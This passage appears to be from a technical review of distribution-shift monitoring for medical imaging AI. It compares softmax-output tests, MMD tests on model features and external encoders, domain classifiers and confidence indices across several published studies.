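| Task-null changes, logit test | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Task-aligned changes, feature test | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Task-aligned changes, logit test | 3 of 6 | all 4 larger ones |
| Altered images, feature test | 58 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Altered images, logit test | 31 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

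The surprising results are in the rows for the task-aligned changes. These changes raised all five logits by the same amount (0.25, 0.5 or 1). A rise of 1 takes a probability from 10% to 23% before recalibration. In the DenseNets, the feature test detected more of these changes than the logit test did, even though the team had deliberately shifted the logits. In the second pair, the feature test detected none of them.

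The DenseNets' results may be partly due to their five logits rising and falling together. More than 90% of the logits' variance lay along a single direction, and a uniform rise is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation if it lies roughly along that direction. The team reports this concentration but cautions that it doesn't by itself explain the difference in alarm rates. For a softmax classifier, the same rise would have been a task-null change because, as Zöngür and colleagues note, adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. These classifiers compute each probability separately, so the rise did change their probabilities.

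The feature test may have failed in the second pair because of the dilution described earlier, in which components that a shift leaves unchanged add noise to the MMD. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) simulated two Gaussian distributions whose means differ in a single coordinate. The power of the MMD test fell as they added more coordinates, whatever bandwidth they chose.

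But dilution should affect both pairs, since both tests used 64 components. The difference may come from how the classifiers were trained. The DenseNets learned their features and their head together on chest X-rays, which tends to give the directions that matter for diagnosis high variance. In the second pair, the head was trained on features made for photographs, and it may rely on directions with so little variance that the first 64 components leave most of them out. Badea and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

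### What 64 principal components leave out

They did show that the reduction can hide a change completely. For the DenseNets, they built another task-null change at right angles to all 64 retained components. The feature test missed it in all six attempts, with p-values between 0.56 and 0.87, although it had detected every other task-null change. This miss was harmless because the change did not affect the outputs under study. But the test would also miss a shift that raised the error rate if that shift lay outside the retained components.

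Zöngür and colleagues point out that there is no theoretical reason to expect low-variance directions, which the reduction discards, to have little effect on a classifier's output. Shifts may even be easiest to detect in those directions. In *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, Tveten (2019) proved that if the mean of only one of two correlated variables changes, the distribution of the low-variance component changes more than that of the high-variance one. In simulations with 20 and 100 variables, low-variance components were again the most sensitive on average, though the result varied a lot with the type of change.

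Keeping more components made the feature test more sensitive. It raised an alarm in 92% of the altered-image cases with 16 components and in 98% with 256. But over the same range, the distance between the average features became a worse predictor of how much the classifier's probabilities deteriorated.

The approximate MMD creates a smaller gap of the same kind. To save time, it replaces the Gaussian kernel with 256 randomly chosen wave functions and compares their averages in the two samples. Choi and Kim (2024) prove in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* that, for any fixed number of these functions, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions that the test detects hardly more often than its false-alarm rate, however large the samples. The exact Gaussian MMD doesn't have this weakness, but nothing suggests that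 the weakness affected the results here.

### Predicting the rise in Brier score

A test can raise alarms over harmless changes and still be useful if its statistic grows with the damage. Badea and colleagues' main measure of damage was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if it is absent). Lower is better, and both DenseNets scored 0.056 on the unaltered images. The researchers measured how much each alteration raised the score but did not set a threshold above which a rise counts as harmful.

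For each monitoring signal, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the rise from the size of the signal. They fitted it on nine families of alterations in one model and tested it on the tenth family in the other, which gives 20 tests. For a signal to be useful, its rule has to beat a forecast that always predicts the average rise in the nine training families. That forecast was off by 0.0148 on average.

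The distance between the average predicted probabilities in the two samples, one of the simplest signals, was the best. Its forecasts were off by 0.0068, less than half the naive error. The distance between the average logits (0.0104) and the MMD of the probabilities (0.0126) also did significantly better than the naive forecast after correction for multiple comparisons, but the two signals from the features did not. The MMD of the features had an error of 0.0164, slightly worse than the naive forecast, even though the test based on it had raised an alarm in nearly every case. An error estimator modelled on one by Amoukou and colleagues did no better, but it explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images, so this was a weak trial of that method.

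The success of the average probability is partly built into the measure. If an alteration changes a patient's probability from $p$ to $p + \Delta$, and the outcome is $y$, the squared error changes by

$$(p + \Delta - y)^2 - (p - y)^2 = \Delta^2 + 2\Delta(p - y).$$

In a well-calibrated model, $p - y$ averages zero among patients with the same $p$. If $\Delta$ is also unrelated to who is ill among those patients, the last term averages out, and the rise in Brier score is the average of $\Delta^2$. A signal that measures how far the probabilities have moved is then nearly a direct measure of the damage. In the DenseNets, this signal accounted for 97% of the variance in the rise. The team acknowledges the overlap, and adds that the labels still matter through the last term.

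This shortcut depends on the diagnoses staying the same, as they did in all 30 conditions. During a pneumonia outbreak, the average predicted probability should rise because more patients are ill, and a rule fitted to blurred and rotated images would wrongly classify that rise as damage.

### Why AUC and F1 give a different ranking

The team also forecast other measures of damage in the same way. The table gives each signal's error as a multiple of the naive forecast's error, so values below 1 are an improvement. Calibration error is the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. F1, computed at a fixed threshold, combines the share of flagged patients who have the finding with the share of patients with the finding whom the model flags.

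| Signal (DenseNet-121 pair) | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Average logit | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD of probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD of logits | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Average feature | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD of features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The best signal for the Brier score is the worst for AUC and F1, while the MMD of the features is the worst for the Brier score and the best for AUC and F1. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cancer model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC, but it would lead doctors to advise even the highest-risk women against advanced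 surgery.

A made-up group of four patients, two ill and two healthy, shows how far the measures can diverge. In one scenario, all the model's probabilities fall by half. In the other, one ill and one healthy patient swap probabilities.

| | Before | All halved | Two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10 |
| Healthy patients | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.025 | 0.20, 0.05 |
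| Average probability | 0.163 | 0.081 | 0.163 |
| Brier score | 0.286 | 0.384 | 0.336 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| F1 at a threshold of 0.18 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Halving the probabilities changes their average a lot but doesn't change the AUC. The swap changes the AUC but not the average, and no test on the outputs could detect it because the four probabilities are the same. F1 changes only when a patient's probability crosses the threshold, so a small change in probability can affect it a lot and a large one may not affect it at all. F1 is also a questionable target. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, it was the only one that met neither of their two criteria for a sound measure, one of which is that the correct probabilities should give the best expected score.

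The average probability ranked the alterations by damage fairly well on every measure, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.79. But it failed to forecast the size of the damage to AUC and F1, because the same change in probability came with a much larger drop in AUC in some families of alterations than in others.

Badea and colleagues suggest considering feature signals when a hospital cares about ranking or about decisions at a threshold. The table only weakly supports this. On AUC, the MMDs of the probabilities and logits came within 0.02 of the MMD of the features, so most of the reversal is a difference between averages and MMDs, whether they are computed on probabilities, logits or features. The two output MMDs were also the only signals in the table to beat the naive forecast on every measure. The team added the AUC and F1 forecasts after the main analysis and did not test them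 for significance.

They also forecast the loss of AUC from each of the two parts of the feature change separately. The null-space part, which can't affect the logits, gave slightly better forecasts than the part that can, with error ratios of about 0.66 and 0.72 respectively. The null-space part presumably works as a measure of severity, since a stronger blur changes both parts of the features and also lowers the AUC more. It could fail on a new kind of shift that changes the features a lot but the outputs little.

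In the second pair of networks, the average probability again forecast the Brier score best, with a ratio of 0.40. The MMD of the features reached 0.59 there, so it doesn't always fail as it did in the DenseNets.

### From own features to an external encoder

Keeping only some of an embedding's principal components hides any shift confined to the discarded directions, whichever network produced the embedding. Roschewitz and colleagues, for example, kept 32 components of each external embedding, so their test would also have missed such a shift.

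The two artificial changes don't transfer directly to the external embedding $g(x)$, because they rely on the deployed model computing its outputs from the vector being changed. The deployed model never uses $g(x)$, so adding a vector to $g(x)$ in any direction leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and an experimenter would learn nothing about the encoder from doing so. The experimenter would have to alter the images instead and see how both networks respond.

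There is still an indirect argument that most of an external embedding behaves like a null space. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) fits linear maps from one vision network's features to another's, and reports that their leading principal components match closely. If such a map predicted a DenseNet's features from an encoder's embedding, the five logits would depend on at most five directions in that embedding. A 768-dimensional embedding would then have at least 763 other directions in which a shift could trigger an alarm without affecting the five findings. The paper fitted and evaluated its maps on everyday photographs, so extending the argument to chest X-rays is an inference. Such maps are also imperfect, and a harmful shift could lie in the part of the DenseNet's features that the map fails to predict.

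Networks differ in which changes to an image affect their activations. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal activations matched those for a natural image. When they matched a late layer, people mostly couldn't recognise the result, and other networks tended not to recognise those images either. Two images can therefore produce nearly identical activations in one network and very different activations in another. Many of these images look like noise, so the experiment doesn't show how often a new scanner or a new group of patients would cause such a disagreement.

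The second pair of networks in the study by Badea and colleagues comes closest to an external encoder, since a hospital might well choose a general-purpose network trained on photographs for monitoring. In that pair, the feature test flagged 57 of 60 image alterations but none of the six deliberate shifts in the outputs, even though the head computed its logits directly from the tested features. If the deployed model were a separate network, the embedding might carry even less information about that model's outputs, but the study didn't test that arrangement.

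## Which shifts do encoder tests catch, and which do softmax tests catch?

On medical images, encoder tests are better at catching changes of scanner or patient group, and softmax tests are better at catching changes in how common a disease is. This pattern took some years to emerge because softmax tests did better on most kinds of shift in the first large comparison. In all the benchmarks, the procedure is roughly the same. An experimenter creates a shift on purpose, repeatedly draws a reference sample and a shifted one, and measures each test's detection rate, the share of draws in which it raises an alarm.

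### The first comparison

Rabanser and colleagues used small images from two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They condensed the images in several ways, including principal components of the pixels, random projections, the outputs of a classifier, and two autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then rebuild it), one trained on the reference data and the other left with random weights. They also tried a domain classifier, a network trained to tell reference images from recent ones. If it beats chance on images it wasn't trained on, the two samples must differ. They didn't test a general-purpose pretrained encoder of the kind a hospital would use.

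The shifts included noise, a mixture of rotation, displacement and zoom, and adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations computed to fool the classifier. Another shift removed some or all images of one class. Averaged over all of them, the softmax test detected 47% of shifts with 100 recent images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The best MMD test used the untrained autoencoder and reached 61% with 1,000 images, the largest sample on which the team ran it. With 1,000 images, the two tests compared as follows:

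| Shift | Softmax test | MMD, untrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 10% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 23% | 30% |
| Strong noise | 87% | 100% |
| Mild rotation, displacement and zoom | 70% | 63% |
| Medium rotation, displacement and zoom | 90% | 70% |
| Strong rotation, displacement and zoom | 97% | 87% |
| Adversarial changes | 83% | 40% |
| One class removed | 40% | 30% |

The softmax test had its largest lead on adversarial changes, which are designed to alter the classifier's outputs. The autoencoder did better on medium and strong noise. These rates come from only five random splits of the data, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

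Part of the softmax test's success came from the KS test rather than the softmax outputs. When the team ran an MMD test on the same outputs, the detection rate with 1,000 images fell from 70% to 50%, the lowest rate among the six representations tested with MMD. A likely reason is that a confident classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. If its confidence falls from 99.9% to 99%, the output vector barely moves, so the MMD barely changes. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect a small drop in confidence if many images share it.

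### Detectors trained on the shift itself

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, made a similar comparison of the softmax test, a domain classifier and an MMD test, using 130,486 retinal photographs from California. Their classifier graded diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They created shifts by restricting the recent sample to one group, such as women, patients of one ethnicity, patients with other conditions such as cataract, or images of only adequate quality.

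The domain classifier did best overall. After training on 1,000 images, it detected the quality shift every time with 500 test images, while the MMD test detected it 42% of the time. The MMD and softmax tests did about as well as the domain classifier when all the recent patients had other conditions, but neither could reliably detect a change to only women or only Latin American patients. Even the domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect the change to only women 79% of the time.

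Roschewitz and colleagues cite the study by Koch and colleagues in their preprint as evidence that MMD tests are less accurate than the alternatives. However, the study provides little evidence about external encoders, because Koch and colleagues used no pretrained encoder. They trained the kernel of their MMD test on each shift, using a network that learned to maximize the MMD between reference and recent images. To save memory, they also shrank the images from 512 to 96 pixels a side. A domain classifier restricted to the same size still detected 98% of quality shifts, so the small images were not the main problem. The team suspects that such a kernel is harder to train than a classifier, but this difficulty doesn't arise with a frozen encoder.

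The domain classifier had done much worse for Rabanser's team, with detection rates of 21% at 100 images and 51% at 1,000. Their classifier had to learn from half of the available images, and their test counted only how many of the rest it assigned correctly. Koch's team gave the classifier separate training images and compared its average scores on the two samples. Averaging preserves the difference between an image assigned with 51% confidence and one assigned with 99%, which counting discards. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, also found that continuous scores outperformed right-or-wrong counts.

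They derive the best possible score for such a test as well. For samples of equal size, it is

$$h^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)},$$

the probability that image $x$ came from the reference data. The formula contains only how common each image is before and after the shift. The deployed model's loss doesn't appear in it, so making a detector more powerful doesn't make it any better at picking out harmful shifts.

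### Five encoders on medical images

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the first broad test of external encoders on medical images. They used four datasets and three tasks: detecting pneumonia in two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and PadChest), assessing breast density in mammograms (EMBED), and detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs pooled from three sources. They varied the share of women in the chest X-rays, the mix of scanners in PadChest and EMBED, the mix of sources for the retinal images, and the class frequencies in each task. The shifts were partial. In PadChest, for example, the share of women fell from 51% to 25%, whereas Koch's team had removed all the men.

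For each shift and sample size, the researchers drew 200 pairs of samples and recorded how often each test raised an alarm. Recent samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 images for chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and from 50 to 250 exams for mammography. With 200 draws, a detection rate of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The uncertainty for a new hospital is larger, because all the draws came from the same validation and test images and used the same trained classifier.

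The MMD test ran on the features of five networks, all with the same ResNet-50 architecture:

- a network with random weights
- a network trained to classify the everyday photographs of ImageNet
- the deployed model, which makes this a test on its own features
- a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet
- a self-supervised network trained on the same kind of medical image

The two self-supervised networks were trained with SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of an image and trains the network to match them with each other and tell them apart from other images. For retinal photographs, the team added RetFound, a public self-supervised model with a different architecture, trained on many retinal images.

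The softmax test detected less than 5% of the gender shifts in chest X-rays, no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. The self-supervised encoders detected 85% on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The ImageNet classifier and the deployed model's own features did worse than the self-supervised encoders, and both missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in the RSNA data, even with large samples. Training with labels apparently removed much of the information about a patient's sex from these features, or left it too faint for the test to detect.

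In mammography, the softmax test detected 25% of scanner shifts with 250 exams. Every feature test except the one on the random network detected at least 80%, including the test on the deployed model's own features. The softmax outputs are computed from those same features, so most of the information about the scanner was lost between the deployed model's features and its outputs. This fits the null-space experiments by Badea's team, in which the feature test flagged 97% of altered images and the logit test flagged 52%.

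The softmax test sometimes detects a change of scanner. In their conference version, Roschewitz and colleagues average detection rates over one prevalence shift, one gender shift and one scanner shift in PadChest. With 1,000 images, the softmax test averaged 60%. If it again detected no more than 5% of gender shifts, it must have detected at least 75% of scanner shifts, even if it caught every prevalence shift. The change of scanner evidently altered the pneumonia classifier's outputs much more than the change in the proportion of women did.

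The softmax test, however, detected more prevalence shifts than any feature test did. The feature tests detected less than half of them on average, even with 1,000 images. In PadChest, where the share of pneumonia cases rose from 4% to 20%, the test using the self-supervised ImageNet encoder detected the shift 65% of the time. Such a rise replaces only about one image in six with an image of another class, and pneumonia accounts for a small part of the information a general-purpose encoder captures from a chest X-ray. The softmax test instead uses the classifier's output, which directly estimates the quantity that changed.

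The encoder's training method mattered more than whether it had seen medical images. The self-supervised ImageNet encoder was sometimes better than the one trained on medical images, especially for subtle scanner shifts and small samples. On retinal photographs, all the self-supervised encoders beat the supervised ones, with no significant differences among the self-supervised encoders, so RetFound's specialised training gave no measurable advantage. The comparison may have been too easy to reveal differences among them, because the pooled photographs ranged from high-quality clinical images to phone pictures.

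### Combining the two tests

Each test detects shifts that the other misses, so Roschewitz and colleagues run both and raise an alarm if either detects a shift. The softmax test produces $K$ p-values, one per class, and the MMD test on a self-supervised encoder's embeddings adds one more, so the Bonferroni threshold falls from $\alpha/K$ to $\alpha/(K+1)$.

For the hospital's three-class classifier, there are four p-values, so the threshold is $0.05/4 = 0.0125$. If the encoder test gives $p = 0.03$ one week and the three softmax p-values are all above 0.1, the combined test doesn't raise an alarm, though the encoder test alone would have at 0.05. If the test statistic were normally distributed, a one-sided test that detects a shift 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 would detect it only about 60% of the time at 0.0125.

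For a two-class model, the correction is stricter than necessary. The two probabilities sum to one, so the KS test gives the same p-value for both, and the correction counts one test twice. With many classes, the correction weakens the encoder test most. If the deployed model had 1,000 classes, the encoder test's p-value would have to be below 0.00005, and a permutation test needs about 20,000 shuffles to produce a value that small. A team could avoid this by giving half of $\alpha$ to the encoder test and dividing the other half among the classes, which would still keep the overall false-alarm rate below $\alpha$.

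In the experiments, the gain from running both tests far outweighed this loss. With 1,000 images, the combined test detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time. In PadChest its average detection rate was close to 100%, against 88% for the encoder test and 60% for the softmax test. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, as expected, except in mammography, where the softmax test, and therefore the combined test, raised somewhat more false alarms. The team attributes this to chance differences between small samples in a task with very uneven classes, but the significance level should already allow for those. Another possible cause is that the fixed validation and test sets happened to differ slightly, which would have affected every draw.

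### Identifying the type of shift

After an alarm, Roschewitz and colleagues try to establish whether prevalence, image appearance or both have changed. They first estimate the new class frequencies from the deployed model's probabilities $f_i(x)$, without labels. Let $w_i = q(i)/p(i)$ be the factor by which class $i$ has become more common. If only prevalence has changed and the model's probabilities are correct, image $x$ becomes $\sum_j w_j f_j(x)$ times as common. Dividing by this factor should undo the shift, so the method looks for the weights that bring the average probabilities in the $n$ recent images back to the reference frequencies:

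$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j f_j(x)} = p(i) \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

The preprint defines $w_i$ upside down, as $p(i)/q(i)$, but its other equations use it the right way round.

Suppose pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% of cases. Pneumonia cases have a weight of 5, and all other cases have a weight of $0.80/0.96 = 0.83$. Images that the model gives a 50% probability of pneumonia become 2.9 times as common.

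Next, the method resamples the reference images to match the estimated frequencies and repeats both tests. If the encoder's features no longer differ significantly, it attributes the shift to prevalence alone. If they still differ, the appearance of the images must have changed. In that case, the method also lists prevalence as a cause if resampling removed a significant difference in the softmax outputs.

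The method identified prevalence shifts correctly 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For changes of scanner or image source, its accuracy averaged 89% with 500 images or 250 mammography exams. Mixed shifts were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, it identified a combined change of gender and prevalence 97% of the time in the RSNA data but 75% in PadChest.

The first conclusion depends on the encoder test detecting no shift, which is weak evidence when the test has little power. Suppose a new scanner changes the model's probabilities but barely changes the encoder's embeddings. The softmax test detects a shift, the encoder test detects none after the resampling, and the method wrongly reports a prevalence shift. A hospital might then correct the probabilities for an outbreak that never happened. Roschewitz's team warns that this correction can badly damage a model's calibration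 when the shift is in the images.

Resampling is also harder with a small reference set. If only 80 of 2,000 reference images (4%) show pneumonia, the hospital has to repeat each of them about five times or cut the whole set to 400 images to reach 20%.

### Softmax outputs and own features on ImageNet

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared softmax outputs with own features for three ImageNet classifiers. They used no external encoder. They ran both KS and MMD tests on recent samples of 10 to 1,000 images, and measured each test by its AUC, here the probability that a shifted sample gets a stronger alarm signal than an unshifted one. A value of 0.5 is chance. These are their results for a ResNet-50:

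| Shift | Recent images | Softmax outputs, KS | Own features, KS | Own features, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts together | 10 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| All shifts together | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Unfamiliar objects (ImageNet-O) | 10 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Weak adversarial changes | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Slight zoom-out | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Across all the shifts, the results suggest that the classifier's own features work better for small samples and softmax outputs for large ones, but the kind of shift also matters. ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects outside the classifier's 1,000 classes, chosen because a classifier confidently assigned them to those classes anyway. The photographs' features were unusual enough for the MMD test to detect the shift almost perfectly from ten images, while the softmax test needed about 50. The adversarial changes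 and the slight zoom-out affected every image a little, and the softmax test could combine these small effects over a large sample. The feature tests never detected these two shifts reliably.

The two KS columns are the better comparison of the features. The MMD results are not a fair measure, because the team limited that test's reference sample to 1,000 images to save computation, while the KS tests used 49,000. The figures for individual shifts are also noisy. If each is based on 15 shifted and 15 unshifted samples, one for each random split, chance alone would typically move the AUC by about 0.11. Even so, an AUC of 0.18 is surprisingly far below 0.5, and means that the test usually scored the shifted samples as more normal than the unshifted ones.

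Bar-Shalom and colleagues also propose a test based on the deployed model's confidence. It sets ten confidence thresholds on the reference data and raises an alarm when too few recent images reach them. For the ResNet-50, it had an AUC of 0.95 with 50 images, compared with 0.87 for the softmax test. The test would miss a shift that makes the model wrongly confident, and its AUC was only 0.61 with ten images from ImageNet-O.

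### Why the older and newer results differ

Softmax outputs did well in early experiments and encoders did well in later ones, but these results are compatible because the experiments used different encoders, shifts and tests. Rabanser's team compared softmax outputs with pixels, projections and small autoencoders. Koch's team compared them with a kernel that had to learn each shift from limited data. Neither team used a large self-supervised encoder, the only kind that reliably detected subtle changes in patient sex in the later experiments.

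The shifts also differed. Rotating or zooming an image, or altering it to fool the classifier, tends to change the classifier's outputs. With a different mix of men and women, or of two scanners that were both in the training data, each image is still typical of the training images, and the outputs may hardly change. Koch's results fit this explanation. The softmax test worked when the recent patients had other conditions, which the team thinks probably affected the classifier's predictions, and failed when the recent patients were all women.

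A KS test on a few outputs needs so little compute that it can use every available image, whereas the compute for an MMD test grows with the square of the sample size. Rabanser's and Bar-Shalom's teams therefore gave the MMD test fewer images than the softmax test in their largest comparisons. For a hospital with a few hundred recent images, the experiments of Roschewitz's team are a better guide because both tests used the same samples.

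### Detection rates and the deployed model's accuracy

In these benchmarks, every detected shift counts as a success, whether or not it harms the deployed model's performance. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show that a test protects patients from a failing model. Suppose a hospital has 25 real shifts, and five of them harm the model. A test that detects every shift raises 25 alarms, and a test that detects 80% of the harmful shifts and 80% of the harmless ones raises 20. In both cases, only one alarm in five is for a harmful shift.

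Roschewitz and colleagues don't report how accurate their classifiers were under any of the shifts. The encoder test's better results on gender and scanner shifts therefore show only that it is better at detecting changes to the images. When the share of women changed from 51% to 25%, the pneumonia classifier may have become less accurate, which would have made the encoder test's alarm valuable. But if its accuracy didn't change, a hospital concerned only with accuracy would prefer the softmax test, which raised no alarm.

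Koch and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy for each group they used to build their shifts. Each shifted sample contained only one group, so the accuracy for that group is also the accuracy under that shift. Sensitivity here is the share of patients with disease serious enough for referral whom the classifier flags.

| Recent images only from | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
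| Everyone (no shift) | 87% | 66% | |
| Women | 88% | 66% | Hard, even for the domain classifier |
| Latin American patients | 87% | 66% | Domain classifier only |
| Adequate-quality images | 84% | 66% | Domain classifier perfect, MMD weak |
| Patients with other conditions | 84% | 82% | All three tests |
| Patients of African descent | 83% | 63% | Domain classifier and MMD perfect |
| Asian patients | 90% | 60% | Domain classifier and MMD perfect |
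| White patients | 90% | 54% | Domain classifier and MMD perfect |

The last three shifts were equally easy to detect with enough training images, but accuracy fell by four points in one and rose by three in the other two. For white patients, the classifier's accuracy rose while its sensitivity fell by 12 points, so whether an alarm was useful depends on which measure the hospital follows. The two hardest shifts to detect were harmless on both measures. This is probably because women and Latin American patients made up most of the reference data, so a sample of only these patients looked much like the reference sample and produced similar results. But hard-to-detect shifts aren't always harmless, since the MMD test was also weak on the quality shift, which lowered accuracy by three points. The team acknowledges that a shift doesn't necessarily lower performance and recommends investigating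 an alarm before taking corrective action.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also list the accuracy lost under most of their shifts. The slight zoom-out lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.8 points, and the weak adversarial changes lowered it by 5.2. If a drop of two points is tolerable, only the adversarial changes are harmful, but with 1,000 images the softmax test separated both shifts perfectly from normal samples (AUC 1.00).

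Rabanser and colleagues also tried to judge how harmful a shift is after an alarm. They take the recent images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, obtain correct labels for them, and check how often the deployed model is right. This requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. However, because the selected images are the ones least like the reference data, the method can overstate the overall damage. If a shift affects only a tenth of the images, for example, the method mostly measures accuracy on that tenth.

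In one experiment, the reference data contained photos of 100 objects taken from one side, and the recent data contained photos of the same objects taken from the other side. The tests detected the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The tests also detected a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and the method classified this difference as harmless too.

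## When does the encoder raise an alarm while the deployed model stays accurate?

The encoder can raise an alarm while the deployed model stays accurate for two main reasons. A new scanner, a different stain or a different group of patients may change how a hospital's images look without making the model less accurate. Or the hospital may test so many images that even a trivial change is statistically significant. A change in how common a disease is can also leave accuracy almost unchanged, but the softmax test is then more likely than the encoder test to raise the alarm.

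### Two hospitals with new scanners

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compares two hospitals and shows that the size of a shift can be a poor indicator of harm. The deployed model, PathGen-CLIP, was trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. Its task was to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. The patches came from Camelyon17, a public collection from five hospitals that differ in their scanners and in how they stain tissue. PathGen-CLIP had not trained on images from any of these hospitals. Three of them, which used the same type of scanner, supplied 33,560 reference patches. The other two each used a different scanner.

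Guan and Zhou measured shift in the deployed model's own 512-dimensional embeddings and used no external encoder. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, half of them with tumours, from each of the two new hospitals. They compared each batch with the reference patches using the MMD, the Wasserstein distance (how far one set of points has to move to match the other), the Mahalanobis distance (which scales each direction by how much the reference data vary along it) and the AUC of a domain classifier. They divided every score by the average score of batches drawn from the reference hospitals.

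| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 times baseline | about 25 times baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times baseline | about 270 times baseline |
| AUC of the domain classifier | about twice baseline | about twice baseline |
| Change in the model's AUC for tumours | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The domain classifier had an AUC near 1.0, where 0.5 is chance, so it could tell the new patches from the reference patches almost perfectly. Every measure would have raised an alarm at both hospitals, but the model failed at only one of them. At the other, the model did slightly better than before, even though the Mahalanobis distance was twice as large.

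The way PathGen-CLIP classifies an image helps to explain this. It compares the image's embedding $\hat z$ with the embeddings of two sentences, $\hat t_{\text{tumour}}$ and $\hat t_{\text{normal}}$, one describing a patch with a tumour and the other a normal patch. With two classes, the softmax formula reduces to

$$p(\text{tumour}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha\, \hat z^\top(\hat t_{\text{tumour}} - \hat t_{\text{normal}})\right)},$$

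where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The probability depends only on where the embedding lies along a single direction, the difference between the two sentence embeddings. A new scanner can move the embeddings a long way in other directions without changing any prediction, much like the task-null changes described earlier. At hospital 4 the shift did affect the predictions. Many probabilities moved towards 0.5, and those for tumours and for normal tissue overlapped. At hospital 5 the two groups stayed well apart.

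The result is less solid than the 20 batches from each hospital suggest. Hospital 4 has only 34,904 patches, so its 20 batches of 5,000 must share many of them. The study also compares only two shifts, one harmful and one benign, so it can't show how often a new scanner is harmless.

### Confidence as a second signal

Guan and Zhou suggest checking the deployed model's confidence as well. One version of their index averages the distance of each predicted probability $p_i$ from 0.5 and doubles it:

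$$\mathrm{CDI} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - 0.5\right|.$$

The confidence index is 1 when every prediction is certain and 0 when every prediction is 50/50. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at hospital 4 and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at hospital 5, and AUC moved in the same direction both times. A second version of the index, based on entropy, gave the same directions. With only two hospitals, an index that rose or fell at random would also match both of them a quarter of the time. The size of the change in the index did not indicate the size of the change in AUC, which was much larger at hospital 4, where the index changed less.

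The index has a direction, whereas the softmax test responds to any change in the probabilities. Based on the reported figures, the softmax test would have raised an alarm at both hospitals. Each level of confidence corresponds to two probabilities, one on either side of 0.5, so if average confidence changes by 0.09, the cumulative distributions of $p(\text{tumour})$ must differ by at least 0.045 somewhere. With 33,560 reference patches and 5,000 recent ones, a KS test gives a p-value below one in ten million for a gap of that size. The smaller change at hospital 4 gives a p-value below 0.01.

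Confidence can also fall without the model getting worse. Suppose a model's index is 0.9 for normal tissue and 0.7 for tumours. If the share of tumours rises from 20% to 50%, the overall index falls from 0.86 to 0.80, as large a fall as at hospital 4. The model scores each kind of tissue as before, so its AUC doesn't change. Guan and Zhou avoided this problem by keeping every batch half tumour and half normal, which a hospital can't do without labels.

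Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar check for their tabular monitor, which would raise an alarm only if it detects a shift and the model's average confidence has fallen by more than a set amount. The confidence condition can only remove alarms, so it can't add false ones. It would have prevented the alarm at hospital 5. But they derive the link between confidence and accuracy for an idealised shift and a well-calibrated model, and they acknowledge that modern networks are often overconfident. If a model stays confident while its accuracy falls, the check removes an alarm that the hospital needed.

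### Benign shifts in tabular data

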